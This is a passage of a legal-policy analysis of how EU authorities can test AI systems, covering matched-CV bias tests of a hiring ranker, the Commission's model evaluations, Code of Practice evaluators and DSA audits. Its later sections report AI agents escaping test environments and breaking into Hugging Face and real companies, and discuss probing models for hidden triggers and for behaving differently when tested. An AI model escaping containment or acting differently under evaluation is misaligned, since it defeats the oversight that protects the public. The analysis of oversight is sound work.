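A customer contract can hardly override a power that the law gives an authority, so the provider's terms of use are a weak objection to testing with invented CVs, even if they forbid it. A better objection is that the 2026 amendments let the AI Office order access to AI systems "in addition to" the general powers, which suggests that the general powers don't include such orders. This weakens the position of a national authority that orders the provider to open a free account or raise a limit on queries. Covert purchases are unaffected, because buying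 a licence doesn't compel the provider to do anything.

A national law that expressly allowed covert tests of online systems would remove most of the legal doubt. Without one, an authority takes the least legal risk if it buys a normal licence and uses only the functions available to customers. The 80 uploads in the earlier protocol meet that condition, but breaking into the provider's servers to copy the model would not.

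### From a suspicion to a correction

Suppose the covert test finds a gap of 1.4 points between men's and women's names. That could give an authority sufficient reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, in which case Article 79 requires the authority to evaluate whether the system complies with the AI Act. Authorities can also act on a journalist's test, because the Market Surveillance Regulation lets them use any finding or information as evidence. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, and Osborne Clarke's consolidated text shows that these include infringements of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so the provider may have to report the gap.

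If the authority finds a violation, it sets a deadline of at most 15 working days for the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system. Retraining a model and testing it again in three weeks would be difficult, so the provider might have to switch the scoring off or return to an older version. The correction must cover every copy on the EU market. If the provider does nothing, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country. If neither the Commission nor another member state objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other member states must act too.

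The authority will mainly struggle to show which rule the gap breaks, because the Act sets no maximum gap. The authority could argue that the provider's risk management should have caught the bias. It could also use Article 82, which lets an authority demand measures against a high-risk system that meets all the requirements but still endangers fundamental rights.

Article 80 deals with providers that wrongly classify their systems as not high-risk. The Act exempts some Annex III systems, such as those that only do preparatory work, and the software company might claim that its ranking only prepares the recruiter's decision. However, the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and scoring applicants on their experience almost certainly counts as profiling. If the company claimed that the software only sorted files, an output test could refute this by showing that scores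 rise with years of experience.

Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also request tests. Under Article 77, as amended in 2026, they request a system's documentation from the market surveillance authority, which obtains it from the company if necessary. They keep any power they have under other laws to ask the company directly. If the documentation doesn't show whether discrimination occurred, the body can request a test of the high-risk system, which the market surveillance authority must organise within a reasonable time and with the body's close involvement. An equality body could use this to get the matched-CV test it can't afford, provided its country has a market surveillance authority able to run it.

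Article 84 requires the Commission to designate at least one AI testing support structure, so authorities don't each need their own laboratory. The Act sets no deadline for this. These structures test systems at authorities' request, develop methods and give technical advice. Under the general rules for such facilities, they work only for public bodies and are paid for their services. A shared facility could keep one set of matched CVs in many languages and use it to test products for all 27 member states.

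### Systems that the AI Office supervises

Since the 2026 amendments, the AI Office alone has supervised AI systems developed by the same company group as the general-purpose model they are built on, and AI systems that are, or are part of, very large platforms or search engines. The first category has exceptions, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, but hiring systems are not excepted.

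A national authority supervises the ranking system if the software company licenses its language model from someone else. If Google sold a ranking system built on its own Gemini model, the AI Office would supervise it. Employers using it would remain under national supervision unless they belonged to the same group as the provider. The AI Office could therefore be responsible for a complaint about biased scores, while a national authority would handle a complaint about one employer's badly chosen cut-off. A national authority with good reason to suspect a violation can ask the AI Office to intervene, and the AI Office must reply within four months on whether it will.

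The AI Office has all the powers in Article 14(4), and Article 75a gives it more. It can order a company to provide access to its AI system and explain the system. This power is the clearest basis in the AI Act for making a company open a hiring system to an input/output test. The Office can use its powers before it opens a formal investigation, but it must notify the company when it opens one, so any covert test should come before that.

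The AI Office can also order a company to retain data and documents. The weights may count as data, but the order wouldn't clearly oblige the company to keep an old version usable. An auditor might then have the scores from a disputed vacancy but be unable to repeat the test.

During an inspection, officials can copy records, seal rooms and ask staff for explanations. They can enter only premises in the EU, though the AI Office can also inspect remotely. If national law requires a court's permission, the AI Office must apply for it, and the court carries out the limited review described earlier.

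The AI Office may appoint independent outside experts and auditors, or borrow staff from national authorities with their agreement. The amendments don't specify how the Office should choose or pay the outsiders, or what would make them independent. The Office can reclaim all its costs, including its own staff costs, from a company that broke the rules.

A company that refuses to cooperate risks periodic penalties of up to 5% of its "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" per day. This presumably means 5% of an average day's turnover, or about €13,700 a day for a company with an annual turnover of €100 million. A provider might well pay this for a few weeks to delay a damaging test. It would also risk a separate fine for disobeying the order, which for large companies can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

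The company can also offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding. For example, the ranking system's provider might promise to have an outside auditor run matched CVs through every new model. The AI Act doesn't require external audits of hiring systems in general, but a binding commitment could make them compulsory for one provider. The AI Office must publish its decisions on commitments and violations, including when it closes a case because it found no violation.

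Rejected applicants may get little direct help from the evidence. Information that the AI Office collects under Article 75a may be used only for the purposes of the AI Act, so a provider could object if an equality body wanted the scores for a discrimination case under national law.

### Data protection audits

Article 58(1) of the GDPR lets data protection authorities demand information, carry out "data protection audits", obtain all the personal data they need, and access premises and data-processing equipment. These powers cover the employer, which decides how to use applicants' data, and any provider that processes the data on the employer's behalf.

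The GDPR doesn't define a data protection audit, so an authority could limit itself to interviews and documents, but it could also make an employer run matched CVs through its account. It can also obtain real applicants' scores, which would show differences between groups that fictitious CVs can't reveal. The authority would judge the results against the GDPR's principle that companies must process personal data fairly. The regulation's recitals say that profiling should not have discriminatory effects on people because of traits such as ethnic origin or religion.

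In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million, partly over the algorithms that managed its riders, and ordered it to check their results for errors and discrimination. An authority can therefore use the GDPR to act against a biased work algorithm without relying on the AI Act. But neither law sets a maximum gap between groups, and Zaccour and colleagues noted that data protection authorities often lack the resources for technical audits.

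### The Dutch test of chatbots as voting aids

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), has published a large input/output test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat, which it ran before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025. According to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025), the AP used 1,500 fictitious voter profiles and asked the chatbots for the three parties that best matched each. Firstpost's *Don’t let AI chatbots tell you how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* reports that the AP based the profiles on established Dutch voting aids, which compare a voter's opinions with the parties' positions.

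Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56% of cases. For one chatbot, the share was over 80%. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA.

With 1,500 profiles, the margin of error on the 56% is only about 2.5 points. But the figure would not prove bias by itself, because those two parties might have been the right answer for many of the profiles. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) provides stronger evidence. The chatbots almost never named the BBB, CDA, SGP or DENK, even for voters whose positions matched one of those parties perfectly. In Krafft's terms, this was an oracle-based analysis. The oracle was unusually good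 because, although political scientists may disagree about how to advise an undecided voter, a voter who agrees with a party on everything should see it near the top of the list.

The test results apply only to the versions available in October 2025, and real voters probably ask vaguer questions than the test's profile-based questions.

The AP could question the chatbots without any special power because they were public, but it needed a power to have them changed. For voting advice, it could do little beyond issuing a public warning. Van der Burgt, speaking for the authority, told Euronews (2025) that chatbots should decline requests for voting advice, as they do requests for help making improvised weapons. Euronews also reported the researchers' view that giving voting advice might make a chatbot a high-risk system. That is uncertain because the high-risk class covers systems *intended*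 to influence voting, and the provider largely defines its product's intended purpose.

If the AP repeated the test today, the AI Office would be responsible for enforcement under the AI Act, because each of the four chatbots runs on a model made by the chatbot's own developer. Dutch authorities could still do the testing and send the AI Office the results.

### Who could test the ranking system

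| Authority | Today | From 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| National market surveillance authority | Can check only rules already in force, such as the ban on emotion recognition at work | Can test against all the high-risk requirements |
| AI Office, for systems it supervises | The same | The same, and can order access |
| Data protection authority | Can audit the employer and the provider | No change |
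| Equality body | Depends on national law | Can also request a test under Article 77 |

For now, the data protection authority is therefore best placed to test the ranking system for bias. It may remain so for years if the provider sells the system before the December 2027 deadline and doesn't significantly change its design, because the high-risk rules then won't apply. A market surveillance authority could at least check the provider's claim that nothing has changed by demanding information on versions with the same technical characteristics. It could also rerun any CVs it had tested on the system before the deadline. Very different scores would justify further questions, though routine retraining can change scores too.

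Every member state has a working data protection authority, but market surveillance for AI is much less advanced. Only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their single point of contact by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

Some countries have settled who is responsible for supervising AI. Spain has a dedicated AI supervision agency, Italy assigned the role to its cybersecurity agency in a law of September 2025, and Finland's supervision law took effect in January 2026. In Germany, the upper house cleared the way for a law that concentrates market surveillance in the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator. TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG* welcomed this and called for capable supervisory structures to be set up quickly, though the association represents testing companies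 that stand to gain business from strict supervision. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on 6 August that Denmark had not yet designated a national supervisor for the rules that had just taken effect.

Designating an authority doesn't guarantee that it can run tests. In its February 2026 report, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland*, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens blamed delays on the late designation of supervisors, their funding, and missing standards. It rated Dutch progress on supervisory powers as insufficient, a lower rating than six months earlier.

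The AI Office is also short of staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and their main job is to examine general-purpose models, not hiring software. The 2026 amendments provide for adequate resources for the office, subject to the EU's budget procedure. By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

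A statistician, a recruitment specialist and a lawyer could run the matched-CV test on one product, and a shared testing facility could supply the CVs. They would first have to know which products to test, but the AP found only limited public information about which hiring systems are available and which organisations use them. The EU database should list new systems once the high-risk rules apply, but providers won't have to register older systems that remain unchanged.

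## Commission evaluations of general-purpose AI models

A company that builds a ranking system often licenses the language model inside it from a larger developer. A national authority then supervises the ranking system, while the AI Office supervises the model. A fault in the model can affect every product built on it, including competing ranking systems. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint experts to do so. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced any such evaluation.

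### From the provider's own tests to a fine

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, a summary by the certification company Nemko, lists the extra duties for models with systemic risk. These are the most capable models, whose failures could seriously harm public health, security or fundamental rights across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations).

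Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make them misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. The article doesn't require an outsider to run any of the tests. A recital mentions independent external testing as one option alongside internal testing.

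If the Commission doubts that a provider has met its duties, it has four main powers.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | It needs them to assess compliance |
| 92 | Test the model, or appoint experts to test it | One of two legal grounds applies |
| 93 | Require the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model | To require risk reduction, an evaluation must have raised a serious and substantiated concern |
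| 101 | Impose a fine | The provider intentionally or negligently broke the rules, ignored a request, refused access or failed to carry out a measure |

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For large companies, the limit is whichever is higher.

The Commission can learn a great deal from documents, but it needs an evaluation before it can use Article 93 to order a provider to reduce a systemic risk. A provider can avoid such an order by offering commitments, which the Commission may make binding.

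European Commission's *Article 92* sets out the two grounds for an evaluation:

- The AI Office may test any general-purpose model to assess whether its provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
- It may test a model with systemic risk to investigate such risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission.

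The AI Office has to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, in both cases. But when it investigates a systemic risk, such as the risk that a model might help people build biological weapons, it can start testing without requesting documents first.

A problem with the ranking system would more likely fall under the compliance ground. Suppose the software company finds that its licensed model scores CVs lower under women's names, and that the model's documentation doesn't mention this. Article 53 requires model providers to disclose their models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build on them, and Article 89 lets those companies complain to the AI Office. If the provider's answers didn't resolve the issue, the Office could run matched CVs through the model. The results would help show whether the documentation was adequate, but not whether the finished ranking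 system discriminates.

### What the procedural rules do for a test

Under Article 92, the Commission may request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

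A decision requesting access must specify the technical means, the components of the model, the conditions and the deadline. The provider therefore can't decide which parts are relevant, and it knows what it would have to challenge in court. The decision may also set minimum technical requirements, including how many queries the evaluators can run in a given time.

The number of runs a provider allows at once can decide whether a test is feasible. Suppose the evaluators want to show that an AI agent breaks out of its test environment in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs. By the 3/n rule, they need about 30,000 runs without a breakout. If each run takes an hour and the provider allows only one at a time, the test takes more than three years. With 1,000 running in parallel, it takes 30 hours.

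Evaluators' access can extend beyond an API to internal access, source code, weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, up to everything the provider's employees can reach. Evaluators can use the weights to search for hidden triggers, and the hosting infrastructure to check whether the barriers around an agent work. They may also inspect and change the model's state while it runs. For example, they could suppress the internal signals linked to recognising a test to see whether the model behaves differently.

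Access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, so the Commission would struggle to justify demanding the weights for a matched-CV test. Article 92 doesn't name weights, but it mentions source code only as an example of a broader category, so a provider's objection that an implementing regulation can't add weights to the law would look weak.

Providers must also remove technical and other constraints that would materially impede an appropriate evaluation. For example, many providers block users who repeatedly ask about dangerous chemicals. Unless the provider lifted this safeguard, an evaluator testing what the model could do without it would lose access partway through the test.

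The Commission may require the provider to switch off logging that would track the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. If the provider can't see the test questions, it can't train the model on them or tune its safeguards to them, so the questions remain useful for testing the next version.

Switching off the logs doesn't hide the evaluation, so the evaluators should still compare the answers they get with those that ordinary customers get. They may also need to test the logging. If a provider relies on monitoring to catch criminals who misuse its model, evaluators can't test how well the monitoring works while it is switched off. They could run one part of the test with it and another without.

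### How the Commission chooses its experts

The Commission can choose outside experts through an open call and keep a standing list of those it selects. It can also choose them through the EU's procurement procedures or directly appoint members of the Scientific Panel. In June it appointed 60 experts to the panel, some with experience in technical auditing, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve for two years, and most work in academia, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

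When assessing an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources. It must also consider contracts with the provider concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. Finally, it must consider the expert's earlier appointments by the Commission, presumably because an expert who depends on repeat work may also feel pressure.

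These are factors to weigh, and none automatically excludes an expert. A strict ban on recent contracts could have excluded many of the people best able to do the work, such as METR's staff. The rules are weaker on later employment. An expert must remain independent throughout the appointment, but the regulation does not stop the provider from hiring her the month after it ends, and the prospect of a well-paid job could influence her judgement.

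The provider may object to an expert by submitting reasoned observations. The Commission may end the appointment if the provider has "manifestly and unequivocally" proved that the expert doesn't meet the legal criteria of expertise, independence, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The provider can therefore expose a real conflict of interest but can't reject an expert for being strict. Experts must also protect confidential information, which gives the provider less reason to resist extensive access.

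### Interim measures and the provider's defence

The Commission can use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings that might lead to a fine. It can also order urgent interim measures before then, including keeping a model off the market, but only if it finds a risk of serious damage and, on a first look at the evidence, a breach of the Act.

An interim ban could give evaluators time to finish testing before customers get the model. It could also stop the provider from releasing a new version every two weeks while they work. But a suspicion that only testing could confirm isn't enough for a ban, so the Commission would first need other evidence, such as an incident report or a whistleblower's documents. A provider might argue that the AI Act doesn't allow the Commission to create interim measures through an implementing regulation. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already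 lets it restrict sales.

If the Commission plans a fine, the provider gets at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. Lawyers and technical experts from outside the company can normally see the unredacted file, but they may not share its contents with the company. They could point out that the evaluators used an outdated version of the model or miscounted failures, without revealing the test questions to the provider's engineers. But the Commission must generally give the provider every document that the findings mention, with only confidential parts redacted. Those documents could reveal some test questions, so the evaluators would be wise to keep others in reserve.

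The regulation doesn't require providers to preserve old versions of a model, and it sets out no method for proving that the tested version is the one customers use. The Commission could ensure that it tests the right version by demanding, in its access decision, access to the servers that handle customers' requests. Preservation is harder to ensure because a provider may have deleted a model before the Commission asks for it. The regulation also doesn't require the Commission to publish evaluation results.

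### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

Providers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties. Its safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk. Besides testing a model internally, signatories promise to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate it for each systemic risk they have identified. Every signatory must consider four risks:

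- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The promise has two exceptions. A signatory doesn't need external evaluators if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already gone through the full process. It also doesn't need them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

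Both exceptions depend heavily on the provider's judgement. The provider decides whether a model is similarly safe, partly from quick benchmark tests. If those tests miss a new ability, the model can go without the outside evaluation that might have found it. The search for evaluators can fail because the provider offers too little time or pay, and few organisations can do this work. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an AI Office workshop on what qualifications and independence to expect from evaluators.

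After release, signatories also promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, unless the model is similarly safe. The access covers the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, if one exists, and any written reasoning the model produces. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against evaluators for publishing findings if the evaluators follow certain rules, such as giving the company time to fix a vulnerability. Outside researchers have few other protections this specific.

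A statutory duty to obtain external evaluations would still be stronger than the Code. Companies choose whether to sign the Code, and a non-signatory can try to comply with the Act by other means. The Commission can fine a provider under Article 101 for breaching the Act, but not for breaching the Code. A signatory that skipped an external evaluation would find it harder to rely on the Code as evidence of compliance, but the Commission would still have to prove a breach of Article 55, which doesn't mention external evaluators. The provider also chooses the evaluator and may pay it, so the evaluation is what Hartmann and colleagues call a second-party audit. An expert whom the Commission appoints under Article 92 has no contract with the provider.

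About two dozen companies had signed the Code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer had signed. If a company that hadn't signed released a dangerous model without any outside evaluation, the Commission couldn't hold it to the Code's commitments. Article 92 would be the most direct way to get the model tested.

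### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its power to investigate and fine model providers on 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal questions, each titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55.

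Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described some of the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how they monitor use after release, and how they respond to safety recommendations from outside. It also asked how much access they give external evaluators, so it can now compare developers' practices with the commitments in the Code. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

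The Commission didn't send the safety questions to every provider, because it was already in close contact with some. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request, and the company then risks a fine for failing to reply.

The AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about the summer's security incidents, because it judged the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model for compliance when information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. Voluntary documents don't count towards this ground, but the Office can use it to start an evaluation if the formal replies are also insufficient.

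*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission's questions covered how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed afterwards. The Commission also asked about reports that newer models are technically harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. This implies that it had not begun an Article 92 evaluation of either company. There is no public sign of one elsewhere, though the Act doesn't require the Commission to announce evaluations. Opening proceedings wouldn't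 automatically start an evaluation, since the two steps are legally separate.

Uuk describes an open letter in which three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell call on the Commission to move faster. They want it to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They argue that the strictest duties rely on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU needs to be able to check those declarations.

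The argument for evaluations is strong where a company's safeguards are in question. OpenAI could answer a question about its test environments honestly and still be wrong, because it missed or failed to act on earlier signs of breakouts. Evaluators with access to those environments could try to break out of them.

The AI Office probably could not run several such tests at once. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported in the spring that 40 people at the Office worked on AI safety, and Stan put the evaluation unit's staff at 36 in July. The Office can add outside experts and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. But the Hugging Face investigators needed six days to examine part of one incident, and a thorough evaluation of several companies' safeguards would take much longer.

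### Models that escape during internal testing

The Commission may also lack legal power over the models that caused the most alarm. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act before a model or system goes on the market. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened during tests, as did one that Google reported in September. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes how a Gemini model entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, after finding information online and guessing login details.

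Lawyers have argued that the exemption means the Act doesn't apply to this testing, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the cases as a test of that question. The Act's text gives the lawyers good support, because its definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. On this reading, a company that hasn't yet released a model has no duty under Article 55 to assess its risks.

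The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that Commissioner Virkkunen called the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents. People familiar with the planned proceedings told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

Article 55 gives this view some support because it requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. If everything before release were exempt, the word "development" would seem to have little purpose. The lawyers can answer that the duty starts at release and then covers risks that arose earlier, such as poisoned training data.

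Under Article 2(8), the exemption also doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI *system* for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The agents' accidental escape fits this definition badly, even though they broke into a real company, because nobody intended them to attack Hugging Face.

The Commission has a better argument if the model, or an earlier version of it, was already on sale. The exemption covers only activities before release, so it wouldn't cover further tests of a released model. Stan reports that one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face breach was Sol, the company's flagship. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat later development by the same provider, built on the same large training run, as part of one model's life cycle. If the courts accepted this, a provider couldn't avoid the Act by calling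 each new version a separate, unreleased model. But the guidelines don't bind the courts, and the argument wouldn't help with a model trained from scratch.

Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. This suggests that OpenAI thought the Act might apply, but it is weaker evidence, because a cautious company may report an incident without accepting that it has to.

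*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers must follow the Act's ordinary rules wherever its exceptions don't cover them, even if they work outside the EU. The paper doesn't make clear where those exceptions end for an escaped agent.

The answer may depend on which power the Commission uses. A request for information is the easiest to defend, because an escape during testing is evidence about the company's security and risk assessment methods, which it also uses for models on sale. The Commission can also evaluate a released model to find out whether it tends to escape in the same way. An order for access to an unreleased model is the hardest to defend. In the Hugging Face case, it might also come too late, since OpenAI has deactivated the main model.

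The Commission could not fine the company for the July breach alone, because Article 101 began to apply on 2 August 2026 and EU law forbids punishing conduct with a penalty that didn't exist at the time. It would need a breach that continued on or after that date, such as a faulty risk assessment that the company kept using. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each request for information or access restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

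If the courts accept the lawyers' reading, a company could run its most capable model internally for months before the Act's duties for that model began. During that time, outsiders could test the model only with the company's consent, as in the Hugging Face investigation. The legislature could close this gap by applying Article 55 from the start of a large training run. It would then have to decide how much testing a small laboratory must do on a model it may never sell.

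## Yearly independent audits of very large online platforms

Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), very large online platforms and search engines must commission an external audit every year, even if nobody suspects them of wrongdoing. By contrast, the Commission can choose whether to evaluate a general-purpose model.

The duty applies to services that the Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), these include services run by Meta, Google, X, TikTok, Temu and Zalando. LinkedIn is also designated. Suppose it buys the ranking system and builds it into the page where employers review applicants.

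### What the platform must commission

The audit covers all the DSA's due-diligence duties, plus any promises the platform has made under the DSA's codes of conduct. Some duties are simple, such as publishing a contact point, but others require judgement. Article 34 requires the platform to assess its "systemic risks" each year, including risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, and Article 35 requires it to reduce them. Article 27 requires it to explain how its recommender systems work. The DSA defines these systems to include software that sets the order in which information appears, so LinkedIn's ranking of applicants would probably count.

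The platform chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. It must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer her questions. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets out the detailed rules, adds access to staff, IT systems, testing environments and subcontractors. It also counts errors in a testing environment among the misstatements an auditor must watch for. LinkedIn's auditor should therefore ask whether the test copy of the ranking system scores CVs the same way as the live one.

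Article 37 sets three specific limits to protect the auditor's independence:

- She may not have provided other services on the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to for 12 months afterwards.
- She may not audit the same platform under the DSA for more than ten years in a row.
- Her fee may not depend on the result.

The European Commission interprets "other services" broadly enough to include even a one-off test of a platform's content moderation, but it excludes financial audits. The accounting firm EY audits Google's and Meta's services under the DSA, and has also long audited the accounts of Meta and of Google's parent, Alphabet. A firm in that position might worry about losing the financial audit work as well as the DSA contract.

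For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who can't reach a conclusion must explain why. If the overall opinion isn't "positive", the auditor recommends specific measures, and the platform has one month to adopt a report on how it will carry them out. If the platform decides not to carry out a measure, it must give reasons and describe any alternative measures. It must publish the audit report and its own report within three months of receiving the audit, though it may remove confidential information.

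### When the auditor must run tests herself

The auditor needs a "reasonable level of assurance", which the Delegated Regulation defines as high but not absolute. The auditor estimates three risks to decide how much evidence that takes. Inherent risk is the chance that the platform breaks a rule because of what it does and how people use it. Control risk is the chance that the platform's own checks miss an error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too.

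The regulation gives no formula, but accountants often multiply the three:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the ranking system has an unlawful gap and a 40% chance that LinkedIn's checks would miss it. To keep the audit risk at 5%, she needs tests that would miss such a gap at most 25% of the time. If LinkedIn has no checks, this limit falls to 10%, so she needs more evidence.

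Article 10 of the Delegated Regulation always requires the auditor to test the platform's internal controls and to analyse information about its compliance with each duty. She has to test the algorithm itself only if she has reasonable doubts about the information she has received, or considers a test necessary. The recitals state that methods for algorithmic systems "should include tests", and mention simulated environments, scraping and adversarial testing, but recitals can't create a duty that the articles leave out. An auditor could therefore confirm that LinkedIn runs a monthly bias check and read the logs without uploading a CV to test the algorithm herself.

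Outsiders could make that harder to justify by publishing a matched-CV test that shows a gap. The regulation's examples of grounds for doubt include Commission guidance and regulators' reports, but not journalists' findings. The list isn't exhaustive, though, and an auditor who ignored a well-documented gap would struggle to claim she had used professional scepticism. She may also rely on published work by researchers who obtained platform data under Article 40.

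### The first designated chatbot

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first AI chatbot designated under the Digital Services Act, according to Stanciuc's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026).

ChatGPT's DSA designation rests on its 159.1 million search users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's search function will now be subject to independent audits. It is less clear how an auditor should treat an answer the model gives without searching the web, perhaps in the same conversation as a search.

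OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. The first audited period starts then, and the auditor has up to a year to finish the report. OpenAI may therefore not receive it until January 2028, and the public may not see it until April 2028.

Under the Delegated Regulation's recitals, an auditor of chat functions built on large language models should begin with the provider's controls. If these are weak or inconclusive, she should combine several methods, including tests of the system. The Dutch data protection authority's voter profiles would suit such a test, because effects on elections are among the systemic risks that OpenAI must assess.

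### How EY audited YouTube's recommendations

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) examines the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which cover August 2023 to June 2024. EY wrote the YouTube report. To check whether users could control their recommendations, EY's staff changed the settings and compared YouTube's recommendations before and after. They found that the settings influenced the system's main parameters, and YouTube passed.

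This was an input/output test, but EY didn't report how much the recommendations changed, and it's unclear how many accounts its staff used. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) quotes EY's general rule for sample sizes. If something happened more than 250 times, EY checked 25 cases. For smaller numbers, it checked 10%, with a minimum of five. If it found an exception among 25 cases, it checked at least 15 more. The paper criticises EY's reports for not linking these samples to particular audit criteria.

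EY also wrote that it had "validated with reasonable accuracy" that YouTube distinguishes minors from adults. It gave no accuracy figure and didn't describe the method.

A more informative test would use simulated accounts, which Solarova and colleagues also favour. An auditor might give 200 accounts the same viewing history, switch personalisation off in half of them, and compare the recommended videos. The auditor would also need to measure how much recommendations differ between accounts with identical settings, for the same reason that the CV protocol repeats an unchanged upload.

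Other auditors handled the same duty differently. EY passed Facebook and Instagram, reporting that the setting existed and was easy to reach. KPMG gave TikTok a negative conclusion, saying it couldn't determine whether the settings had worked throughout the audited period, because it lacked evidence on all the changes to the recommender systems.

Solarova and colleagues see a pattern in which auditors who admit the limits of their evidence give negative conclusions, while unsupported claims of success lead to positive ones. Four reports are too few to show that this holds generally, and the confidential versions may contain more detail. But anyone who compared the published conclusions would wrongly infer that YouTube's controls had passed a test that TikTok's had failed.

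### Results since 2024

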